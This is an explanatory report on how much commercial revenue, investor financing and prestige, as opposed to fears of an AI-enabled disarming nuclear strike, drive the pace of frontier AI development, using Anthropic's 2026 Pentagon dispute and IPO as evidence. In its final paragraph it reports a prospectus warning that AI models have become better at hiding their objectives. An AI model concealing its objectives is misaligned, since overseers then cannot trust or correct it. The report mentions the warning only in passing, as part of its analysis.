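# Commercial and prestige pressures on the pace of AI development when the strategic case for racing weakens

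## The strategic case for racing and what would weaken it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Companies do most of that work, chiefly in the United States and China, and several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Politicians, executives and security analysts often describe the contest between the two countries as a race. The strategic case for racing is their most serious reason for wanting to win, a military argument that a state must build advanced AI first because a rival that got there earlier could dominate it.

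Commercial and prestige pressures push in the same direction. Commercial pressure comes from revenue, market share, financing and company valuations. Prestige pressure comes from the standing that a state or leader gains by appearing to lead. Both would remain if the strategic case lost its force, but it is unclear how fast they alone would drive development.

In its strongest form the strategic case has four steps:

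1. Developers build AI that far exceeds human ability in science, engineering and planning.
2. One state has this AI months or years before its rivals.
3. That state uses it to find, disable or intercept a rival's nuclear weapons, so that the rival can no longer retaliate.
4. The leading state can then coerce the rival on any matter, including its territory and its form of government.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the strategic case for racing in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. His model was the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed a large Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 troops. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could be just as decisive because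 it would compress decades of military research into a short time. He extended the claim to nuclear forces, arguing that better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and automated factories would build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

The strategic case for racing depends mostly on the nuclear claim. Aschenbrenner himself distinguished AI from stealth and hypersonic missiles, technologies in which a state can fall behind and still keep the military balance. AI differs from them only if it gives dominance over a rival that cannot respond, and a nuclear-armed rival can respond as long as its weapons can survive an attack.

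### Secure second strike

A state has a secure second strike when it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating nuclear force. Attacking such a state is suicidal as long as enough of its weapons survive, so their survival matters more than the size of the arsenal. The United States spreads its weapons over silos, bombers and submarines. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also mount missiles on trucks, which crews drive between hiding places.

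The political effect is that a state's strength no longer determines whether it can coerce others. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea. The country's economy is tiny beside those of its adversaries, yet none of them can safely invade it. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

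### The dispute over AI and deterrence

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, think that secure second strike, the assured ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, will probably survive advanced AI. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, Rodriguez (2026) asked them about three ways a country could take that ability away from a rival: destroying all of the rival's weapons at once, cutting the networks its leaders use to order a launch, and shooting down the missiles it fires back.

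Submarines are the hardest target because seawater blocks radar, the search area runs to tens of millions of square miles, and modern boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide under water. AI could combine sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar to pick out faint traces. But an attacker has to find every submarine at once, since one may carry as many as 200 warheads, and the defender can respond with jamming, decoys and recordings of submarine noise. AI helps an attacker more against missile trucks, because software can search satellite images far faster than analysts can, but the defender has cheap remedies, such as netting over roads, dummy vehicles and faster driving.

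Winter-Levy saw the largest uncertainty in command networks, which AI-assisted hackers might find a way into. Even that might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order a retaliatory strike if the state has ceased to exist, and the Soviet Union built a system to launch one automatically. In missile defence, the side that fires the missiles has the advantage because a decoy usually costs much less than an interceptor.

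No state can rehearse any of this. A president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons relying on a system that nobody had tested against the real target. Fearon stresses the same point. He argues that thousands of uncertain steps must all go right together, and he cannot see how any AI could reliably estimate the odds without trials.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge a large exception to their argument, which assumes that defenders have time to respond. If AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, an attacker might gain a temporary opening. If the improvement lay in analysing intelligence that the United States already collects, a rival might not notice it. US policymakers and most academic theorists also disagree about how successful an attacker must be. Policymakers have long valued limiting damage, such as losing two cities rather than twenty.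 Most theorists reply that a tenth of the Russian arsenal would be devastating enough to deter anyone.

Govind Pimpale (2026), of the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the danger to deterrence is real, and that the expense of defeating it has protected it more than physics has. An attacker must prevent the rival from launching on warning, find its submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept the surviving missiles and overcome the taboo on nuclear use. All of this is possible in principle but has been prohibitively expensive.

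Pimpale's central concept is the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to neutralise a weapon that the other side has added. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI did most of the engineering for the leading state, and its interceptors fell to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the advantage would shift to the defender. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold. The leader could then afford constellations of radar and laser satellites to detect submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More precise warheads with smaller yields might reduce the deaths from a nuclear strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the taboo against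 using nuclear weapons. A lagging state could build more silos and submarines, but each might cost it more than the leader paid to defeat it.

The cost estimate is the part most open to doubt. Pimpale draws on the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. Eliminating those costs would make the product two or three times cheaper. For a tenfold fall, manufacturing and components must also become much cheaper. Pimpale thinks they will, since much of the price of a component is itself engineering and testing, but that forecast depends on the first one, that research and administration costs will fall.

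Timing is another difficulty. In a longer analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimated that a state would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into a usable first strike, and he put the current American lead over China at about seven months. Unless the gap widened, a rival that close behind would have similar AI well before the leader had finished its satellites and interceptors. Pimpale thinks the gap may widen once AI contributes enough to its own development.

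The case for racing also depends on who the rival is. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, which assumes very powerful AI, argues that the United States probably could not disarm China, because China could use its own AI industry to repair its deterrent. Russia and the smaller nuclear states have much less capacity to do this, and deterrence may protect them only for a time.

Deterrence between the United States and China therefore looks likely to hold if progress is gradual, but the effect of a sudden leap is much harder to judge. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario, meant as an illustration rather than a forecast, in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. The science of detection would then overtake the newest American missile submarines before the last of them had made its first deployment.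 Pruet and colleagues also interviewed senior national security figures, none of whom claimed to be able to predict how AI would affect international security.

### What remains if deterrence holds

Even when weakened, the strategic case for racing remains substantial. Nuclear threats are credible only over interests for which a state would plausibly risk its own destruction. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) apply this point to the loser of an AI race. If the United States lost, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, where the side with better conventional forces would usually prevail. The loser would be safe from invasion but much weaker abroad, and proxy wars might become more common.

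One source of such an advantage is better targeting, which Fearon thinks could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, although he guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it. Cyber operations are another, since a state that finds software flaws first can break into its rival's systems or repair its own. AI could also help intelligence agencies, which already collect more data than their analysts can read. Economic growth and faster research would add to a state's resources but give it little power to coerce a nuclear-armed opponent over interests the opponent considers vital.

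Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for American leadership on similar grounds, without relying on a disarming strike. It calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, citing the military balance, cyber operations, faster research in fields such as semiconductors and biotechnology, and the danger of automated repression. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it competes with the Chinese developers it wants the US government to restrain, though its reasons may still be sound. The company also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

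A secure second strike prevents any country from winning the race outright by disarming its rival. If the winner could disarm the loser, arriving a few months late might be fatal, and almost any risk taken for speed would look justified. If the winner instead gains better targeting, better hacking and faster growth, a few months' delay means something closer to losing those advantages for a few months. A government would still want to lead, but it would have more room to weigh speed against expense and the chance of accidents.

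### The counterfactual and the three meanings of speed

Governments act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that decision-makers' expectations affect stability more than the actual rate of progress does. The question is therefore how much slower development would be if governments came to believe that deterrence holds.

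Answering it requires changing that belief while holding everything else constant, including the technology, the companies, their investors and the wish of states to lead. The answer is an amount of time. Suppose companies would reach a certain level of capability in 24 months as things stand, and in 27 months if governments no longer feared a disarming strike. The strategic case would then account for three months, and other pressures would explain why the delay was not longer.

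One government may change its mind about nuclear deterrence while the other does not. Confidence in deterrence is also better founded when the AI race is slower, because defenders need time to adapt, and a very fast race undermines it.

"Speed" can also mean how quickly companies improve their models internally, how quickly they release them to the public, or how quickly data centres are built. These can move at different rates. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, but gave it only to selected partners.

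Some regulation would widen that gap. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes giving government the power to block the deployment of models that pose unacceptable risks. Blocking only deployment would delay a model's release, but the company could keep using the model internally to help build its successor. Amodei notes in the same essay that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies.

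The pace of data centre construction can differ from the pace at which models are improved or released. Data centres run models for customers as well as training new ones, so a company could hold back its next model and keep building to meet demand. Local opposition could also delay a data centre while researchers kept improving models with the chips they had, at least until the shortage of computing power slowed them down. For the strategic case, improvement inside companies matters most, because an army or an intelligence agency can use a model that the public never sees.

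## Who pays for frontier AI: companies, governments and armed forces

Companies pay for nearly all frontier AI development in the United States, with money from customers, shareholders and lenders. The armed forces are one customer among many. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, contrasted AI with earlier military technologies, which the federal government had funded to meet national security needs. Because commercial industry financed most AI and aimed it at civilian uses, the Pentagon had to work out how to attract the firms.

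CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington security policy think tank, similarly contrasts AI with nuclear energy. European academics supplied the first ideas for nuclear energy, the US government built the bomb in the Manhattan Project, and private companies came in a decade later with power plants. In AI, private companies lead while people are still finding out what the technology can do and how it can go wrong.

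The armed forces' share of spending on frontier AI affects what would happen if governments stopped fearing a disarming strike. If armed forces bought most of the output, AI companies could lose much of their revenue when military thinking changed. If armed forces buy very little, most of that revenue would remain, and any slowdown would need another cause.

### The sums on each side

The largest sums go into capital expenditure, spending on long-lived assets, which here are mainly data centres and chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres, and Meta builds on a similar scale for its own products. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, used the four companies' accounts to calculate that their combined capital expenditure was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend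 $720–740 billion over the whole year. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, as Chittum (2026) also reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, or about 65 per cent, and that division also does much ordinary storage and computing. At Google, the vast majority went into technical infrastructure for AI. The total also excludes costs such as the salaries of AI researchers and the data centres that other companies build.

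The four companies' planned spending equals a little over 2 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), which is roughly $32 trillion a year. Not all of this spending counts towards US GDP, because some of the data centres are abroad and much of the money buys imported chips.

Anthropic offers the most exact figures of any frontier developer because it filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $16,286 million in the first half of 2026 and $16,956 million in the third quarter, a total of $33.2 billion in nine months, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1,382 million. Most of the revenue comes from customers who pay by the amount of text and other data the models process, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's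 *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). More than 1,900 customers each brought in over $1 million in the year to September. Investors are the other private source of money, and Anthropic raised $30 billion from them in a single round in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

The military sums are much smaller. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) puts the contract Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025 at $200 million. In court statements in March 2026, the company's executives put recurring revenue, the yearly value of continuing contracts, at more than $150 million for existing and expected Defense Department work, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. They expected more than half a billion dollars from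 the public sector as a whole in 2026.

| Item | Amount | Date or period | Definition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | 2026, company forecasts in October | All capital expenditure, including some unrelated to AI | Fitzgerald |
| The same as a share of US GDP | A little over 2 per cent | 2026 | Ratio to output of roughly $32 trillion | Calculation from the row above |
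| Anthropic's revenue | $33.2 billion | January to September 2026 | Sales to all customers, public and private | Rijo |
| Anthropic's private funding round | $30 billion | February 2026 | One-off investment | Fortune |
| Anthropic's Pentagon contract | $200 million | Signed July 2025 | Value of the whole contract, not of one year | Press Rundown |
| Anthropic's Defense Department business | Over $150 million a year | Estimate of March 2026 | Recurring revenue, existing and expected contracts | The Standard |
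| Anthropic's public-sector business | Over $500 million a year | Estimate of March 2026 | Expected recurring revenue, civilian agencies included | The Standard |

Adding the rows together would count some money twice. Anthropic spends much of its revenue on computing power from cloud companies, which spend it on data centres. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, most of it on computing, and some of these commitments give cloud companies a reason to build now.

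The Pentagon's total AI budget is hard to compare with these numbers, because a programme for autonomous aircraft pays for airframes and engines as well as software, and intelligence agencies keep much of their spending secret. Federal research grants go largely to universities and national laboratories. The grants help train researchers and develop methods that companies later use, but they pay for few of the chips that frontier models need. Even if military AI programmes and research grants together came to $20 billion a year, they would equal less than 3 per cent of what the four companies plan to spend on capital assets in 2026.

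### Taking military demand out

One can estimate how much business a leading developer such as Anthropic would keep without the armed forces by subtracting progressively larger estimates of military demand from the $33.2 billion it earned in the first nine months of 2026.

- Subtracting $150 million, the yearly value of its Defense Department contracts, leaves $33.1 billion, or 99.5 per cent.
- Subtracting $500 million, the expected business of the entire public sector, leaves $32.7 billion, or 98.5 per cent.
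- Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, told the court that "hundreds of millions" of dollars in 2026 revenue might be at risk from Defense Department work alone. Rounding that up to $1 billion leaves $32.2 billion, or 97 per cent.

Each step probably overstates the military share because it subtracts a full year's military revenue from nine months of sales. Anthropic had also lost much of that military business by then, so the total already excludes part of it. However, contractors that use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in their own military products may appear in the accounts as ordinary commercial customers, which would understate the military share.

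The military share of Anthropic's revenue looked larger when the executives made their estimates, and it became tiny mainly because commercial sales grew so much. At the end of 2025 the company's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) was roughly $9 billion. Defense Department contracts worth $150 million would have been 1.7 per cent of that, and $500 million in public-sector sales would have been more than 5 per cent. Public-sector sales also rose fourfold between December 2025 and January 2026, and the company expected them to reach several billion dollars a year within five years.

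Doing the same subtraction for the whole industry requires an assumption, because there is no public total for what the armed forces pay frontier developers. If ten developers each held a $200 million contract, the size of Anthropic's, and the Pentagon spent all of the money in one year, military demand would be $2 billion. That is less than 0.3 per cent of the roughly $730 billion that the four companies plan to invest. The armed forces would have to buy $73 billion of AI services a year to reach a tenth of that investment.

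This comparison of purchases with investment is imperfect. A company earns back the cost of a data centre over several years, so a reliable customer can justify more construction than it pays for in any one year. If the Pentagon promised $2 billion a year for five years, a company might borrow against the whole $10 billion. Even that is only about 1.4 per cent of one year's capital expenditure, before deducting interest and running costs.

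### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic lost most of its Pentagon business while the rest of the company carried on, which makes the episode a rough natural experiment. The two had negotiated for months over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. Amodei refused the Pentagon's wording because American law permits some of the surveillance he wanted to exclude, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

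The talks failed in February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for hostile foreign firms. Hegseth also wanted to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) noted that his words, taken literally, would have cut the company off from a chip supplier it needed to survive. Fortune reported that Amazon, Google and Nvidia might have had to give up their investments in Anthropic, although many lawyers doubted the designation reached that far.

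Anthropic sued in March. Its executives predicted far larger losses outside the Pentagon than inside it. They expected defence contractors and other firms that depend on the Pentagon to withdraw between half and all of their spending, and Rao thought the company as a whole might lose "multiple billions" in 2026. Even $2 billion would be 13 times the recurring revenue from Defense Department contracts. A partner working on a system for the Food and Drug Administration had already switched to a rival's model, ending hopes of more than $100 million in revenue. Talks over deals worth about $180 million with financial institutions had run into trouble, and a financial technology company had halved a $10 million contract.

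Anthropic's revenue nevertheless rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* reports that by about April more than 1,000 customers were spending at least $1 million a year, more than double the number in February. The company also continued to develop models, unveiling Claude Mythos Preview in April and providing customers with two more, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by June.

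Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, traces the loss mainly to computing power that the company rented at short notice and at high prices. That capacity cost $5.0 billion, and a programme that matches employees' donations added a $2.0 billion charge. A shortage of military customers did not cause the loss. Rao had also warned in March that the dispute would make raising money more expensive. It may have done so, but by the end of September Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

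So Anthropic could grow and build stronger models without the Pentagon's money. The cost of the dispute is much harder to estimate, because revenue might have grown even faster without it. The company claimed in September that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It had reason to stress the damage in court and its growth in a prospectus. Publicity also helped the company. Downloads of the Claude app rose 51 per cent on the weekend after OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. But most of the revenue growth came from businesses, with Claude Code, a tool for programmers, a major source.

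The courts also stopped the harshest measures against Anthropic. One court blocked the wider ban within weeks. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of Hegseth's two designations of the company as a supply chain risk, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked the order that would have kept military contractors away from the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon may go on removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. By early September the Pentagon had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI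 work to other suppliers.

The episode is limited evidence about the industry as a whole, because one developer lost a customer and those other suppliers gained the work. The government still wanted military AI as much as before, and on fewer conditions. Nobody has yet observed what happens to American AI companies when the government comes to see AI as less urgent for its security.

### Why a spending share is not a causal share

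A funder's spending share is the portion of the total it paid, while its causal share in the pace of AI is the delay that would follow if its contribution disappeared and everyone else adjusted.

A government's share of spending can differ completely from its causal share, meaning its effect on the pace of development. Suppose a $10 billion data centre is privately funded but needs a government permit. The government's spending share is zero, but it can stop construction on that site by refusing the permit. If the government instead pays half the cost of a centre that the company would otherwise have financed with a loan, its spending share is 50 per cent, but its effect on the pace of construction may be close to zero. Causal shares also need not add up to 100 per cent. When a project needs both money and permission, losing either one stops it, so each can account for the whole effect.

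The government can influence AI companies through regulation as well as purchasing. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce placed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, as Reuters reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions and the models returned. Such an order interrupts sales immediately, but it slows research only if it lasts long enough for the lost revenue to reduce the research budget.

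Several other powers of the state leave little trace in AI spending figures:

- **Export controls** keep advanced chips away from Chinese developers and can leave more of them for American ones, though they also cost American chip makers some sales. CNAS recommends using the controls to keep most advanced computing power in the United States.
- **Permits and federal land** determine how soon a company can start building, and whether it has to win over a reluctant local council first.
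- **Tariffs** raise the price of imported servers and electrical equipment, so an exemption is worth money to whoever gets it.
- **Tax rules** affect when companies have cash. If a company buys $60 billion of servers and deducts the cost evenly over six years, a 21 per cent corporate tax rate saves it $2.1 billion in the first year. If it may deduct everything at once, it saves $12.6 billion in that year. The total saving is the same, but the company has $10.5 billion more to spend early on.

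A decision not to regulate belongs with these, since it leaves the timing of new models to the companies.

Private funding may also serve geopolitical goals. Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead of China, and its prospectus commits the company to working with free societies against AI-powered surveillance by authoritarian governments, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. If a company's founders would build more slowly without a Chinese rival, the strategic case partly explains what the company does, whoever funds it.

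The executives who supply most of the capital talk about customers instead. In October, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, justified the company's spending by predicting that its cloud division could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said that demand still exceeded supply. Fitzgerald counted mentions of "superintelligence" in such earnings calls and found none for Amazon or Google. This is weak evidence about private motives, because executives naturally talk to shareholders about revenue. But it suggests that they can raise and spend these sums without making a strategic argument.

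### Company-driven, state-driven or hybrid

Bowne's account of who finances AI and why supports the view that commercial demand sets the pace of development and the state is a minor customer. CNAS starts from the same view and expects market forces to shape what companies develop and whom they sell it to. If this is right, the pace would change little if a government stopped fearing a disarming strike, because the customers and investors would still be there.

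Others see the companies as instruments, or future instruments, of the state. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected the US government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, once officials understood the military stakes. Minevich (2026), in *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*, treats Anthropic as a national asset and argues that its dispute with the Pentagon could weaken the United States against China. Investors have also had to consider state control, since Anthropic's prospectus lists nationalisation among its political risks. On this view, private companies set the pace of AI development only as long as the government lets them, and a change in how the government sees security could affect that pace a great deal.

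The events of 2026 give this reading mixed support. Hegseth's threat to Anthropic's suppliers and the export restrictions in June both showed that the government can seriously harm a leading developer. But in both cases it was punishing or restraining a company. Neither episode is evidence that the government is the reason development goes so fast, or that companies would have moved more slowly if it had left them alone.

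The evidence better fits a hybrid reading, in which companies supply the money and most of the motive while the state controls some of the conditions they need. CNAS's recommendations rest on this view. It wants the government to influence the market through access to chips, data centre approvals, liability law and its own purchases, and worries that the government would lose this influence if one AI supplier became too big to fail.

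The spending figures show that the Pentagon does not finance the American build-out, which rules out the version of the state-driven reading in which it does. The figures cannot distinguish between the remaining explanations, because officials could grant the same permit or tax break out of fear of China or to promote jobs and growth. If the strategic case weakened, officials who want growth would keep supporting the industry, while those who act mainly from fear would have less reason to.

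One way to tell them apart is to look at cases where an official has to choose between speed and something else. In the Anthropic dispute, the administration was ready to damage one of the country's leading AI companies over the terms of military use. That would be a strange risk for a government that believed a lead of a few months would decide the contest with China. Hegseth argued that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important military operation to fail, and the appeals court accepted this argument. He wanted the armed forces to be able to rely on the models they already had, and he was willing to set back an American developer to achieve that.

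## How investor expectations affect the pace

Investors pay high prices for shares in frontier AI developers because they expect sales to multiply. The developers commit much of that money to computing power years in advance, and then owe payments that only further growth can cover. They would still owe these payments if governments stopped fearing a disarming strike.

Investor pressure varies in strength. A company with a large cash reserve can survive a slow half-year that would bankrupt a poorer one, and some investors would make money if the whole industry built less.

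### The financing cycle

A developer typically goes through five steps, and the last leads back to the first:

1. It sells shares at a price that assumes rapid growth.
2. It signs contracts for computing power that run for years.
3. The payments fall due on fixed dates, whether or not enough customers have arrived.
4. To bring in more revenue, it releases a stronger model, which wins customers from rivals and lets existing customers hand over harder work.
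5. Higher revenue justifies a higher share price, and the developer raises more money for a larger contract.

AI developers sign contracts early because a large data centre can take a year or more to build, and the builder wants a paying tenant before borrowing the money. A developer therefore has to guess how much computing power it will need before it knows how good its next model will be. If it guesses wrong, it either turns customers away or pays for idle chips.

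Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a study of which countries can build their own AI, argue that this cycle is partly responsible for the stream of new models, because developers who need money for training keep announcing models that are only marginally better than the last. That is plausible, but competition would produce frequent releases even among companies that didn't need to raise money.

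The cycle most directly affects how soon a company releases a model. A developer short of revenue can also cut prices or hire more sales staff, neither of which requires better research. But customers quickly switch when a rival offers a stronger model, so a company that depends on fast growth can seldom neglect research for long.

### Where debt and supplier financing tighten the cycle

A company can disappoint its shareholders for years without breaking a contract, but it owes its lenders and landlords fixed sums on fixed dates. Long leases on data centres therefore work much like debt. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's October filing. Some of the debt is held by data centre builders, who can borrow against an AI developer's promise to pay rent. If the developer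 asks to pay later, the builder still owes its bank.

Woodward and Rogoyski think that most frontier developers carry more debt relative to income than almost any other industry would tolerate. Anthropic does not fit that description well so far. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. It reported a headline loss of about $80 billion because the accounts revalued notes that convert into shares as those shares gained value. Anthropic is exposed mainly through the future payments it has promised to make.

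In supplier financing, a company that sells chips or computing power invests in a developer that buys them. The developer spends the investment on the supplier's products, the supplier reports higher sales, and its stake gains value if the developer grows. OpenAI, for example, had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and it paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, one of its shareholders. These figures come from *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis by capefearadvisors that relies on accounts the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified.

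Anthropic has similar ties to several suppliers. Amazon and Google, which both sell it computing power, stood to own more than a quarter of the company together after its listing, according to *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026). The share-trading site Augment reports in *Anthropic's S-1* that Amazon has committed up to $33 billion and will pay part of it only when Anthropic reaches certain milestones. If those milestones depend on growth, slowing down would delay the money just when Anthropic needed it more.

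Supplier financing can also ease the pressure of the cycle. A cloud company that owns a large stake in a developer would lose both a customer and an investment if the developer failed, so it has much more reason to accept late payment than an ordinary landlord or bondholder does.

### What a six-month delay costs: an illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has $8 billion in cash and pays a fixed $3 billion a month for computing power. In the first month, it earns $2 billion after all costs except computing. If it releases its next model on time, these earnings grow by 5 per cent a month. If it holds the model back for six months, they stay at $2 billion until the release and then grow at the same rate.

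| End of month | Cash if the model is on time | Cash if the model is six months late |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $8.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| 3 | $5.3 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 6 | $3.6 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 8 | $3.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 9 | $3.1 billion | –$0.7 billion |
| 12 | $3.8 billion | –$2.4 billion |
| 15 | $6.2 billion | –$2.9 billion |

If the model is on schedule, the developer's earnings overtake its computing bill in month 10, and it never needs new money. With the delay, it runs out of cash in month 9 and needs almost $3 billion more before its earnings cover the bill. It would have to start looking for that money months earlier, when its model was late and it had little else to show investors.

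The delay costs $6.2 billion in earnings over the first year and $20.7 billion over two years. The loss keeps growing after the release because the company stays six months behind where it would have been.

Small changes in the assumptions would nearly or fully close the shortfall. If the developer started with $11 billion instead of $8 billion, it could pay for the whole delay itself. If sales of its existing models kept earnings growing by 2 per cent a month during the delay, the shortfall would shrink to about $60 million. If it could sublet a sixth of its computing power for those six months, saving $500 million a month, it would just avoid running out of money. It would probably have found a tenant in autumn 2026, when cloud companies were reporting more demand than they could meet.

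The same method gives a rough idea of Anthropic's position. Its annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, or $6.75 billion a month. If sales stood still for half a year instead of growing by 5 per cent a month, Anthropic would lose about $5.4 billion of revenue in those six months and $21 billion over the full year. The $146.6 billion it had available at the end of September, before its listing, is about seven times the full-year shortfall.

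Anthropic could therefore afford a six-month delay, but it would still need to keep growing to meet its spending commitments of roughly $895 billion. If these fell due evenly over ten years, a simplifying assumption, they would come to about $7.5 billion a month, more than the company's total sales in October.

### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's postponement

Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. Within days it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, if its peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

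Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Press reports had suggested a valuation of $2 trillion, but the price range the company announced two weeks later implied at most $1.4 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote Bank, told Inquisitr that investors had begun to consider the spending needed to sustain the company's growth as well as the growth itself (*Anthropic targets up to $1.4 trillion valuation*, 2026). AI shares were also falling generally because Democratic gains in the midterm elections had raised fears of stricter regulation.

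Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to sell its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' stock options and similar claims. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported that private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Under the terms that Anthropic (2026) published before the sale, the company was selling 97 per cent of the shares on offer and existing shareholders only 3 per cent, so nearly all the money was available for new spending. Seven strategic partners, including Google and Nvidia, had agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting shares.

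A valuation of $1.5 trillion depends on a great deal of growth. Suppose shareholders eventually want yearly profits of 5 per cent of what they paid, or $75 billion, and Anthropic keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit. It would then need sales of $300 billion a year, almost four times the annualised figure for October. That figure had risen from about $71 billion in late September, so the target is not absurd, but Anthropic would fall far short of it if it settled for slow growth.

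In the prospectus, Anthropic also told investors why it might have to slow down. Nolan reported that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus warns that Anthropic's models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. In November the company added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, which is roughly a doubling in the pace of AI development caused by AI doing much of the research.

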